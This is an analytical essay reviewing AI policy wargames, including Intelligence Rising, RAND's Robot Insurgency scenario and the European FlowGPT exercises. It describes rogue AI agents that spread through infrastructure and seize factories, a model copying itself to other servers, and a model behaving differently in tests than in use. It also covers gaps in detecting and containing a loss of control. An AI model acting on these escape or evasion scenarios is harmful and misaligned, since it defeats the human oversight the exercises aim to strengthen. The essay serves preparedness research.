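The finding on nationalisation mostly restates what the facilitators already believed. According to the study, complete nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West, and this often gave China an advantage. But when the American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators required extra checks, for instance for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. They may well be right about American politics, but the players contributed little to the finding beyond making the attempt.

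In Millennium Challenge the control group reversed losses that had already occurred, so Van Riper could object. A belief built into the adjudication from the start is harder to spot, and its effects are easier to mistake for a discovery. A result is better evidence about people when the rules gave players a real choice and group after group made the same one. Some of the findings that bear on defence meet this standard better than others.

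#### Theft of models and secrets

Theft of research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was among the most common events in the games. Late in the game, one bloc often led in cyber power and the other in research, and the bloc with more cyber power stole from the other. Some thefts came on the final turn, when the victims had no time to respond. Laboratories and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power to defend against an attack they expected, but they could still lose on a dice roll.

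Much of this follows from the rules. Cyber power is a way to win, the slides suggest hacking other players, and spying is an obvious use for a secret action. Four teams with one secret policy action each per turn have 16 to 24 chances to attempt a theft over four to six turns, so at least one attempt is likely. A failed joint defence also doesn't show that pooling is useless, because the dice decided whether it held.

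The rules don't fully explain why the victims so often failed to anticipate the theft. They could have spent actions on defence, and many of them worked in AI or were training to. But most had presumably never played before, and a group on its second game would probably guard its models better. That improvement is a good reason to play the game, but the victims' failure is weak evidence about real laboratories, which employ people whose only job is security.

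The thief in these games is always a government or a company, sometimes an AI-enabled one with tools that find software vulnerabilities automatically. The games cannot show whether the measures that keep such a thief out would also stop a model from copying itself to another server, because no model in them attempts this.

#### Slow governments and falling stability

Government teams mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Some of their players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were pursuing radically transformative AI. Sometimes a government took strong action on AI safety early and then moved on to other goals. Players seldom made audits of laboratories a priority, although most teams deceived the others in some way. American companies in particular often acted without their government's knowledge. When they partnered with it, they often kept the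 final decision over deployment, while the state supplied military protection.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster than their own median estimates, though real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than they had expected.

Two other rules also slow governments down. A government gets only two policy actions per two-year turn, whereas a real one can negotiate a treaty and issue several regulations in the same month. All teams also commit to their actions at once, so a government that waits to see a product before regulating it acts a full turn, or two years, later. Under these rules, governments need unusual foresight to act quickly.

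The same goes for the stability score. In the study's example, it fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China. The designers chose the starting value and decided what lowers the score, so it does not measure anything outside the game. It would be more useful to know which concerns the players ignored while they still had actions left to address them, but a researcher would need a turn-by-turn record of every action to find out.

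It also matters who played the governments. Five of the games took place at conferences. The groups in the other 38 came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, universities, training courses and student societies, apart from three that the study lists as "other". The study has no category for government bodies. According to the study, players on government teams often struggled to come up with inventive or effective regulation. A student's failure to think of a good regulation in half an hour is poor evidence that a ministry couldn't, although ministries can be slow for other reasons. RAND's European sessions with senior officials are a better source on how governments behave.

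#### Broken agreements

Few games produced an agreement to slow the development of radically transformative AI or to develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could use an optional rule called the defection check. Under this rule, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity tried to cheat.

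With four signatories, it can be likely that at least one will cheat even if each usually complies. If each cheated independently with a probability of one in four, at least one would cheat 68 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). The question may also prompt players to consider cheating, in a game that its designers call implicitly zero-sum.

Still, the rule leaves the choice to the players, and it is reasonable to model a treaty by making cheating harder when verification is stronger. If facilitators recorded how strict verification was in each game and which parties cheated, the records could show whether players respond to inspection. A treaty negotiator would learn more from that than from the observation that agreements tend to break.

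#### No delayed deployment

No team in the 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team this choice in almost every game, and many players knew the safety arguments well. Of all the study's findings, this one depends least on adjudication, since any team could have said it would wait.

But the rules did discourage waiting. Suppose again that two teams can each deploy a system with an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If both deploy, both win 64 per cent of the time. If one holds back, the chance of a good ending rises to 80 per cent, but that team does not win, so a player who mainly wants to win will deploy.

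A team has even less reason to wait on the last turn, because it will never get to use the extra time for safety research. A real company that postpones a release can still release six months later. After four hours of play, some players probably also want to see the result of the roll.

Early pauses in some of the study's games also support this explanation. Players paused AI development before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, when they may still have had turns left in which to benefit from pausing. This often prevented a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such caution perhaps less realistic. A designer could test the explanation fairly easily by hiding the number of turns, or by rewarding a team that waits if the world survives.

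#### Players who already worried about AI

At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, which attract people who look for the most effective ways to do good and are often concerned about AI risk. The other groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth. Twenty-eight of the games were in the United Kingdom or the United States.

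This may strengthen the finding about deployment, because if people who worry about AI for a living release a risky system, executives who worry less could be expected to do the same. But the players were acting as companies, and someone who believes that AI companies are reckless will tend to play them recklessly. The finding would then reflect the reputation of AI companies among people who worry about AI. Consistent with this second reading, the study reports that companies generally came across as less responsible than either the American or the Chinese government. Interviews after the games could help separate the two readings, if facilitators asked players whether they had done what they thought right or what they thought the company would do.

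The portrayal of China raises the same doubt. Players portrayed the Chinese government as taking AI safety at least as seriously as the American government, but most players came from the United States and Europe and were less comfortable in Chinese roles. The facilitators also note that a player can perform a role confidently and still portray it inaccurately.

Over the years, the facilitators also became more worried that a state about to lose an AI race would attack the leader, because the runner-up did so in quite a few of their games. But a losing team has little to gain from restraint on the last turn, much as a leading team has little to gain from delay. The attacks may be evidence of how states would behave, or only of how people play a final turn.

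The 43 games offer plausible ways for institutions to fail, and a laboratory or ministry could check each of them against its own procedures. It could ask, for example, who would notice that a model had been copied, or who has the authority to postpone a release when a competitor is about to go first. The designers built much of the race into the games, so Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* went too far in 2025 when it said the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe AI.

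### The participant study and newer versions

The designers meant the game mainly for teaching, but there is still little evidence of how it affects players. The facilitators had the impression that large changes in players' beliefs were possible, and that players came away with more respect for cybersecurity. CSER describes surveys before and after the sessions and promised publications "shortly". In a preprint of the *Futures* study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) listed a forthcoming paper on participants by Mani and colleagues, but it does not seem to have appeared as of October 2026. Such a paper could show that players learn something from the game, but not that what they learn is true, since a game with a mistaken rule may teach the mistake effectively.

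The game has continued to change. CSER lists five versions, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for training AI researchers and high-level decision-makers. A charity founded in 2022, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now oversees the game. By 2025, according to Axios, players could represent companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. This partly addresses a weakness acknowledged in the study, that the game had concentrated on the largest firms while start-ups were producing the most innovative AI. The charity has also presented a newer game, Science 2030, with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes it as a simulation of the next five years of AI in science, so it is further from attack and defence than Intelligence Rising.

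The most interesting change for judging the 43 games came in 2023, when the designers added a "Policy Tree" based on recent research on governing advanced AI. Presumably it gives government teams worked-out policies to choose from, much as the technology tree gives companies research projects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with this tree from their study. Comparing them with the 43 would help show why governments were slow to react. If teams that had good policies to choose from still reacted late, a lack of ideas among the players could not be the whole explanation.

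## Robot Insurgency: RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents

Intelligence Rising ends with a dice roll that determines whether an advanced AI is safe. Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025, is set after that kind of safety failure. Players act as the US government's top security officials and must advise the President on a deadly cyberattack before anyone knows that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it.

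### The Day After method

RAND first used the format to study nuclear weapons. After the Cold War, the US Air Force wanted to understand how Washington might respond as more countries acquired them. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises on four scenarios, with 239 participants from the government, the armed forces, Congress, research organisations and the press.

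Groups of six to twelve people acted as the President's advisers. They worked through three steps and wrote the President a memo at the end of each:

1. "The Day Of" presented a sudden change, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons.
2. On "The Day After", someone had used one.
3. "The Day Before" went back months or years, and the players considered which policies could have made the crisis less likely or less destructive.

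The researchers had considered letting a second group play the new nuclear power. They decided against it because each game might then have taken a different course, making the players' strategies hard to compare. Running such games would also have kept the researchers too busy to observe. The method has therefore lacked an opponent who reacts since its first use, a choice that predates worries about building a dangerous AI.

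In the first half of 1995, RAND used the method to study cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs of an exercise about a crisis with Iran over Saudi Arabia, in which attacks on computer networks could reach the United States.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence later adapted the format to crises over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many researchers define as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Smith and colleagues write that AGI's effects are so uncertain that the government probably can't manage them mainly with policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, and the exercises are meant to show what would be worth preparing before a crisis starts.

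By October 2025 the center had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the series. That comes to 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. The only later total is the "hundreds" of simulations mentioned on RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### Two turns, a week apart

In Robot Insurgency, the players play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares security decisions for the President. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of a post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

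The first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026, and players are to assume that technology and world politics have changed little. An expert briefs them on the attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack has caused disruption across the country, and similar attacks have occurred worldwide, according to an intelligence assessment, but the government doesn't know who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and agree on advice to the President.

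A week later in the story, the committee meets again, now knowing that AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer-controlled machinery around the world and have begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate with anyone. The players advise the President again, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first answers.

A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from the four sessions to list the key issues, the capabilities the players wanted and the missing "playbooks" (ready-made plans). The notetakers also record needs that players only implied, so some entries on RAND's lists are the analysts' interpretations rather than players' requests.

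The scenario also suggested some of the answers to the players. In RAND's summary of the first turn, the government is already weighing military options against suspected states and considering a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. Players might have thought of both options unprompted, but their discussion of them is only weak evidence of that.

### The fifty players

| Participants | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 | Total |
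|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts. Of the seventeen current and former officials, eleven were in the fourth group. The officials came from the departments of defence, state, treasury and commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and some had been deputy secretaries. RAND chose people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, and added others who had shown an interest in AI or were recommended by invitees and colleagues.

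The uneven mix is useful for concerns that came up in every session, because a group of all officials and a group of almost all analysts both raised them. But when a concern came up in only one or two sessions, RAND doesn't say which ones, so a reader can't tell whether experienced officials raised it or missed it.

Nobody in the table represents a company that runs a power grid, a cloud service or a fleet of robots, although the players kept concluding that they would need such companies' help. RAND's 1995 cyber exercises did include people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. Four runs is also a small number, even for this series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants for a scenario about AI-generated viruses.

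### Who did it, and what to do about China

Players disagreed about how to respond mainly because they disagreed about who had attacked. Each possible culprit called for a different policy towards China:

- If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
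- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

The United States can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help coordinate an emergency defence of the world's networks. If it blamed China for an AI's attack, it would drive away the partner whose help it most urgently needed. Mistaking a Chinese attack for an AI's would give Beijing time to carry out the rest of its plan. Players in all four sessions suggested that the government invest in faster analysis and attribution of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

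They also wanted to know where the agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. These questions complicate the choice among the three culprits. An agent built by a Chinese company could escape without Beijing's knowledge, and a state could deliberately release an American model that it had stolen. In either case, investigators might correctly identify the model and the President might still not know whom to treat as an enemy.

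The players thought that different culprits would require incompatible responses. This is more informative than their asking who was responsible, which players will almost certainly do when a scenario withholds the culprit. Evidence from outside the series also suggests that identifying the attacker would take a long time. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, which used working military networks, officials had great trouble identifying an intruder. Players in RAND's 1995 exercises had expected this, and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports the same problem in a scenario about Chinese influence campaigns. The RAND exercises share a method, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than their agreement with Eligible Receiver.

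Attribution mattered much less for emergency measures at home. Players identified several "no-regret" options, meaning steps worth taking whoever the attacker was:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications
- isolating data centres that the attackers may have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles

"No-regret" is too strong a name for the second of these. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who relies on it, perhaps including hospitals, and the government would regret that if the attackers had never been there. The players said they didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have on the economy and society. Still, if a measure makes sense against every plausible attacker, the government can prepare it now and use it before the investigation ends.

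### Disconnecting the right machines

Players in every session wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might control, but doubted the government could do it. Shutting everything down would itself do enormous damage, so they asked for ways to disable only the riskiest systems, but they didn't know which ones those were. To decide what to take offline first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was too general for them to identify what was most at risk.

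For a targeted shutdown, the government would need to know which robots, vehicles and control systems are in use across the country, and it would need arrangements with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, presumably because a compromised machine could ignore an order sent to its software. A switch that lets the government disable millions of machines would also be an attractive target for future attackers. Players in two sessions raised concerns about security and civil rights.

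The 1995 players were more pessimistic, broadly agreeing that no dramatic measure, such as shutting down an infrastructure, would work as a defence. Some doubted that a shutdown was even possible in a crisis. Perhaps the industry representatives taking part had made them more aware of what a shutdown involves. Their scenario was also milder, since nothing in it copied itself from machine to machine. They preferred a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country functioning during an attack. The 2025 players also wanted backups for essential systems, for example in finance, food and health care.

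Players also wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, to judge the threat, help identify the attacker and devise countermeasures. Private companies employ most of the people who could do this, and the owners of the affected networks would hold much of the evidence. Players were unsure whether the government should build its own team or arrange emergency access to the AI companies' experts.

Some of the requests conflict. In every session, at least some players argued that defending against AI would require AI, and asked for a plan to keep developing defensive systems during an attack. Those systems would presumably run in data centres, which other players were planning to isolate. A group that had to write a shutdown list would need to decide which data centres to leave off it.

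Players in two sessions disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to help as in a civil defence campaign, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Vermeer (2025), one of the exercise's designers, soon followed up on the extreme end of that range in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which examines high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. This is a good use of such an exercise, which can identify options that need study but can't show whether they would work.

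### An attacker that never reacts

The script made Robot Insurgency cheap and safe to repeat, and it kept the four sessions comparable apart from small changes RAND made as it gained experience. But RAND made only limited use of the chance to compare them. Smith and colleagues report which concerns came up in one, two or all four sessions, but not what each group finally recommended to the President. Comparing the recommendations could have shown, for instance, whether the eleven officials were quicker to suspect China than the analysts were. With only four groups the comparison would have been rough, but the 1993 team had given up a live opponent so that researchers could compare the players' strategies.

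The script's most serious drawback was that it did not test the players' plans for communicating. In the second turn, all four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Players in only one session pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed for this. The other groups' plans may have depended on the attacker leaving those networks alone. A person playing the agents could have exposed this weakness within minutes by cutting the line to Beijing or sending a false order to a power company.

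Robot Insurgency also revealed a weakness in attribution that a deceptive attacker could exploit, but did not test whether one would succeed. The players' responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible, so an attacker could do great harm by planting evidence that pointed to China. The United States might then spend the crucial week preparing for war with the country whose help it needed most. In the exercise, the culprit stayed unknown for one turn, and then an official briefing correctly identified it. The players also presumably knew that the exercise was about AI, a hint that real officials facing an unexplained attack would not have.

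The agents' silence had a smaller effect. Players wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology so they could communicate with them, but the designers had given the agents no motive and no replies, so players could not have found a motive however well they questioned them. A real AI system might be just as silent, in which case the players' frustration was realistic. But the runs don't show how officials would handle an AI that threatened them, offered a deal or pretended to surrender.

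The script also affects what players can learn from the final discussion. Because the second turn is fixed, a group that isolated the right data centres on the first day might wrongly conclude that isolation is useless.

A branching script would fix part of this without putting anyone in the attacker's role. The designers could write two versions of the second turn, one in which the agents have spread worldwide and one in which they remain in a few networks. They would settle in advance which first-turn decisions lead to each version. All groups would still share the first turn, and players would have a reason to act early. The designers would still be guessing which decisions would have contained the agents, but they would have to publish the guess, so engineers could criticise it.

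Smith and colleagues plan future runs in which players might have a tool that quickly identifies the attacker, or in which the government might already have invested in protecting infrastructure. If some groups had the tool and others didn't, RAND could see whether it changes the players' decisions, and perhaps which capability is worth buying first. That would take many more than four runs, because groups differ a good deal for other reasons. RAND's later report, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, covers 26 loss-of-control games played up to February 2026, but none of its five scenarios is Robot Insurgency.

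### The days before the attack

The runs also did not test prevention, because the attack has already succeeded when the players first meet. The nuclear exercises covered prevention in their third step, "The Day Before". The AGI exercises turned that step into an optional discussion, which only some sessions hold. The discussion collects ideas for prevention, but the exercise does not show whether they would have worked.

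Another group at RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues, studied this earlier period in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They found that governments and developers don't agree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on what the best warning signs would be. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The companies' published safety frameworks also set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

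The missing threshold would make a good subject for an exercise. Employees of an AI company could receive ambiguous signs that a model has copied itself, and would have to decide whether and when to tell the government, and whom to call. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set out clear procedures for raising the alarm and hold regular training exercises on them.

An exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), started closer to this point, with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure and hints that China might have developed AGI. The players had to decide whether to believe the reports. Players of Robot Insurgency don't face that problem, because people have already died in Los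 Angeles. Participants represented China as well as US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, so at least one foreign government could respond to American decisions. The published account doesn't mention anyone playing the AI.

That account is short and omits the number of players and what they decided, so it adds little evidence about how governments behave. One participant, Peter Huang, remarked that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, much as RAND's players did. But it also seemed impossible to him to write a plan that covered every threat. Most of the playbooks that RAND's players asked for are narrower. A plan for contacting Beijing, or for shutting down a particular kind of robot, would be useful in many attacks, and officials could write it without knowing which one to expect.

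## Exercises on human attackers who use AI: RAND, European officials and the US cyber agency

Players of Robot Insurgency had to work out whether China, terrorists or an AI system had attacked them. In most other exercises on AI and security, players face human attackers from the start, such as a criminal gang, a rival state or a terrorist group that uses AI. They can threaten these attackers, arrest them, bargain with them or try to cut off their access to the AI, which gives them more options than players have against AI agents that communicate with nobody.

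### The US cyber agency's exercises of 2024

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks and infrastructure, ran two early exercises of this kind. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) describes the first, on 13 June 2024, as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The exercise lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services took part alongside the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Defense, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024).

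The scenario was a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, and participants worked through what their organisations would tell one another and how. This covers more than attackers who use AI, because the AI may be the target. For instance, someone might tamper with a bank's fraud-detection model without using any AI. Still, unlike Robot Insurgency, the exercise brought together the companies that would hold the evidence and the agencies that would need it.

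Later that year, a second exercise tested a draft playbook for handling AI incidents, whereas RAND's players had no written plan to test. AI companies took part again, as did infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their own systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It explains what companies can voluntarily share about an AI incident and what the agency will do with the information. Companies share more readily when they are legally protected from being sued for it, as they are under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. But in July 2026 CSIS complained that Congress kept renewing the act through short-term extensions. If the act lapsed during an attack, company lawyers might well advise against sharing. A future exercise could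 test this by running the same incident with and without the law in force.

CISA offers its scenarios for others to reuse and lists the exercises' goals, but its page on the series doesn't include results, such as how long participants took to warn one another, what they held back or which parts of the draft playbook failed. The exercises contributed to the playbook, but there is no public evidence that companies and agencies respond better with it.

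### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The three European exercises come closer to the decisions a government would face. RAND's European branch developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They held one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with a total of 45 to 60 senior officials.

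In the first of two turns, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. The officials, playing the Cabinet, can put pressure on the developer, for example to block suspicious users. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the officials can no longer press a company to block its users.

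This is a better use of a fixed second turn than the one in Robot Insurgency, which mainly reveals who the attacker is. Here, a Cabinet that relied on the developer's cooperation learns from the new information that it needs another plan, and nobody has to play the criminals.

#### When crime becomes a crisis

RAND reports that the officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They wanted governments to settle the thresholds in advance. The time they lost in the exercise is stronger evidence for doing so than their request alone.

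Such a threshold would be hard to write. If criminals use AI to attack forty hospitals, each hospital may report an ordinary ransomware case to a different police force. A threshold of, say, ten cases in a week would be useful only if somebody was counting the cases in one place. Criminals who knew the number could also try to stay below it, although competing gangs would find this difficult to coordinate. If the threshold were based on harm, such as the number of hospitals turning patients away, the government would at least not have to establish first whether the attackers had used AI.

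The officials also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Players of Robot Insurgency had the same trouble when choosing which machines to disconnect. A review of the country's most exposed systems would help against both kinds of attacker.

#### Acting against a company the state has funded

FlowGPT's developer was a national champion, a company that the state supports as a strategic asset. Restricting it meant admitting a failure of oversight and accepting the economic cost. The officials also could not independently assess the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them about its risks, and the developer had an interest in playing them down.

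One proposed remedy was to use public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information. But public funding also made the Cabinet reluctant to act. The remedy would probably work best if the government set conditions, such as access for its own testers, before paying. A minister who first asks for that access during the crisis has to threaten a company whose failure would embarrass the government.

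The Cabinet's reluctance was partly built into the exercise, since the designers gave the Cabinet a national champion and an embarrassing history. But the sessions also showed that senior officials found the conflict hard to resolve even in a game, where they gained nothing by protecting the company.

#### Which plans survive the second turn

The officials also prioritized crisis communications with specific, practical advice for those most exposed, and international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They found negotiations too slow during the crisis. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with a few trusted allies or more broadly, possibly even with adversaries.

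Some of the priorities would lose much of their value once the open-weight model was released. Better information from FlowGPT's developer would be little help in understanding a competitor's model. International agreements can restrict a release beforehand, but afterwards they mostly help countries warn one another. Independent testers would still be useful and might find their work easier, since they could download the model, but they couldn't get it withdrawn. Crisis thresholds, reviews of exposed systems and practical advice to hospitals don't depend on which model the criminals use, so a government with little money might start with those.

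Players' proposals for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Restricting access doesn't work against a downloaded model. Simulating attacks works whether or not the model has been downloaded, but it requires people with real attacking skills, so it brings back some of the hazard that a tabletop exercise avoids.

#### Three countries, one set of results

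RAND says that the same issues dominated all three sessions, and it presents the results together. The agreement suggests that the problems are not specific to one government, though the shared scenario accounts for some of it. A comparison between countries would have been most interesting on the national champion, because France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large language models. French officials may find it harder than Dutch ones to act against such a company, but the pooled results don't show whether they did.

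#### Could criminals really do this?

The scenario assumes that AI models can make ordinary criminals much better at cyberattacks. A RAND study from shortly before the exercises gave reason to doubt this. Participants struggled with offensive cyber tasks even with help from AI, which made no statistically significant difference. They almost never solved the harder tasks.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They found that by April 2026 offensive abilities had become much more widely available than with the language models of 2025, even to people without special expertise. Their results are much stronger evidence for the scenario's premise than the officials' willingness to accept it for the exercise. They don't show how many criminals would use these abilities, or how well the agents would do against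 a hospital's defences.

Some of the officials' conclusions were not new either. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) had already recommended that policymakers expand the government's AI expertise and make infrastructure more resilient. The sessions were more useful for showing what a Cabinet struggles to decide, first whether there is a crisis and then whether to act against its own company.

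### Viral Uplift: a pandemic from an AI-generated virus

RAND's Viral Uplift scenario applies the same method to biology. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic while several governments and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. The 119 players, spread over ten runs, included senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. They had to advise on both the outbreak and the race.

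According to Shenk and colleagues, players' recommendations depended on their answers to a few questions, including whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". A government can expand its existing monitoring if AI merely helps existing weapons programmes work faster, but monitoring known programmes will miss most of the danger if AI lets small groups build weapons that only states could build before.

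Players also had to decide whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Pursuing individuals works best when there are few of them and the government knows who they are. Restricting models covers attackers nobody has identified, but it burdens researchers developing medicines. Players worried about the harm to science and commerce. The FlowGPT scenario adds the difficulty that restrictions on one company's model achieve little once an equally capable open-weight model is available.

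A third question was when the United States should threaten or use force. It arises because some of those seeking the weapons are governments, which have territory and armies to lose. Players of Robot Insurgency had no comparable way to deter the AI agents.

#### What the players asked for

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This makes sense because doctors and laboratories need to detect an unfamiliar disease early, whether it came from an AI-assisted laboratory or an animal market. It is closer to a no-regret measure than isolating data centres, because a false alarm in a surveillance system does much less damage.

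They also wanted proliferation monitoring to find out who is trying to acquire such weapons. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and trace uranium shipments, but an AI-assisted biological programme may have few such signs because much of its equipment also has ordinary medical uses. The players were therefore clearer about the need for monitoring than about how to do it. They also asked for more intelligence and counterintelligence. Counterintelligence would presumably include protecting AI models and biological research from spies.

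Running the exercise ten times makes it less likely that one forceful player produced these priorities. But the scenario still influenced them, because every group faced a pandemic, where the lack of early warning is most obvious. Memories of COVID-19 would have pushed players the same way. If intelligence officers in the scenario had discovered the weapon before anyone released it, players might have put proliferation monitoring first.

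#### A threat described by its effects

In their published summary, Shenk and colleagues describe a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus created with AI, without naming a pathogen or a method. A facilitator can make up the other details a Cabinet needs, such as how fast the virus spreads and how many patients die, without helping anyone build it.

But because of this omission, the exercise can't settle whether AI is a multiplier or a game changer, the disagreement that most affected the players' advice. The answer depends on which steps in making a weapon are hard and how far AI helps with each, and a safe scenario leaves that information out. Players can only rely on their prior opinions, however many times RAND runs the exercise.

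Organisers could separate the technical question from the policy exercise by having a small group of cleared specialists study it in private and pass on only a conclusion, such as "a group of five could now do what used to take fifty". They could then give half the groups in the exercise this conclusion and the other half a more reassuring one, and compare the policies they choose. The players would not need to know which steps the AI had made easier.

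### Rival states

In other exercises, the attacker is a government. In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, which it reported on in March 2026, AI gives a rival state an advantage in cyber operations. Players favoured aggressive responses but did not settle how to work with allies or how much to disclose.

Another RAND scenario suggests one reason for the aggression. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who thought the first country to act would gain an advantage wanted more forceful responses. This belief is especially tempting in cyber conflict because an unknown software flaw is valuable only until somebody fixes it, so a state that expects to lose its access to an enemy network soon has a reason to use it now.

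The two open questions are connected. Allies can't repair a flaw they haven't heard of, but each government that is told about it could leak the news. If the United States also wants to exploit the flaw against the rival, it would lose that option by warning everyone. An aggressive response therefore gives it a further reason to keep the flaw secret, and officials who choose such a response without discussing disclosure may leave their allies exposed.

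#### Unrest over AI

In RAND's Societal Warfare scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about AI with an information campaign that draws on fears about lost jobs and unsafe systems. Physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with players acting as federal policymakers. The players had to decide when protests had become part of a foreign attack. This is politically riskier than identifying a hacker because most of the protesters would be citizens with real grievances.

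Players found that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough knowledge of the AI systems involved. They also found that the United States and its allies lacked a way to attribute such a campaign jointly. Both problems concern existing organisations, and a governor's office could check for the first by asking its staff whom they would call.

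RAND also reports that players thought the hostile messages succeeded because their targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. But the players were acting as policymakers, and the unrest was part of the scenario. Testing their explanation would require showing the messages to members of the public.

#### Red Kraken and the logistics software

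The attacker in the CSIS exercise with members of Congress was also a state, China, but an AI agent chose its moves. The opening attacks disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, while railways and airports kept running. By the third and final move, China was attacking the data that logistics software uses to forecast demand and schedule cargo. This would gain China time by delaying American forces' arrival in Taiwan, without causing much permanent damage.

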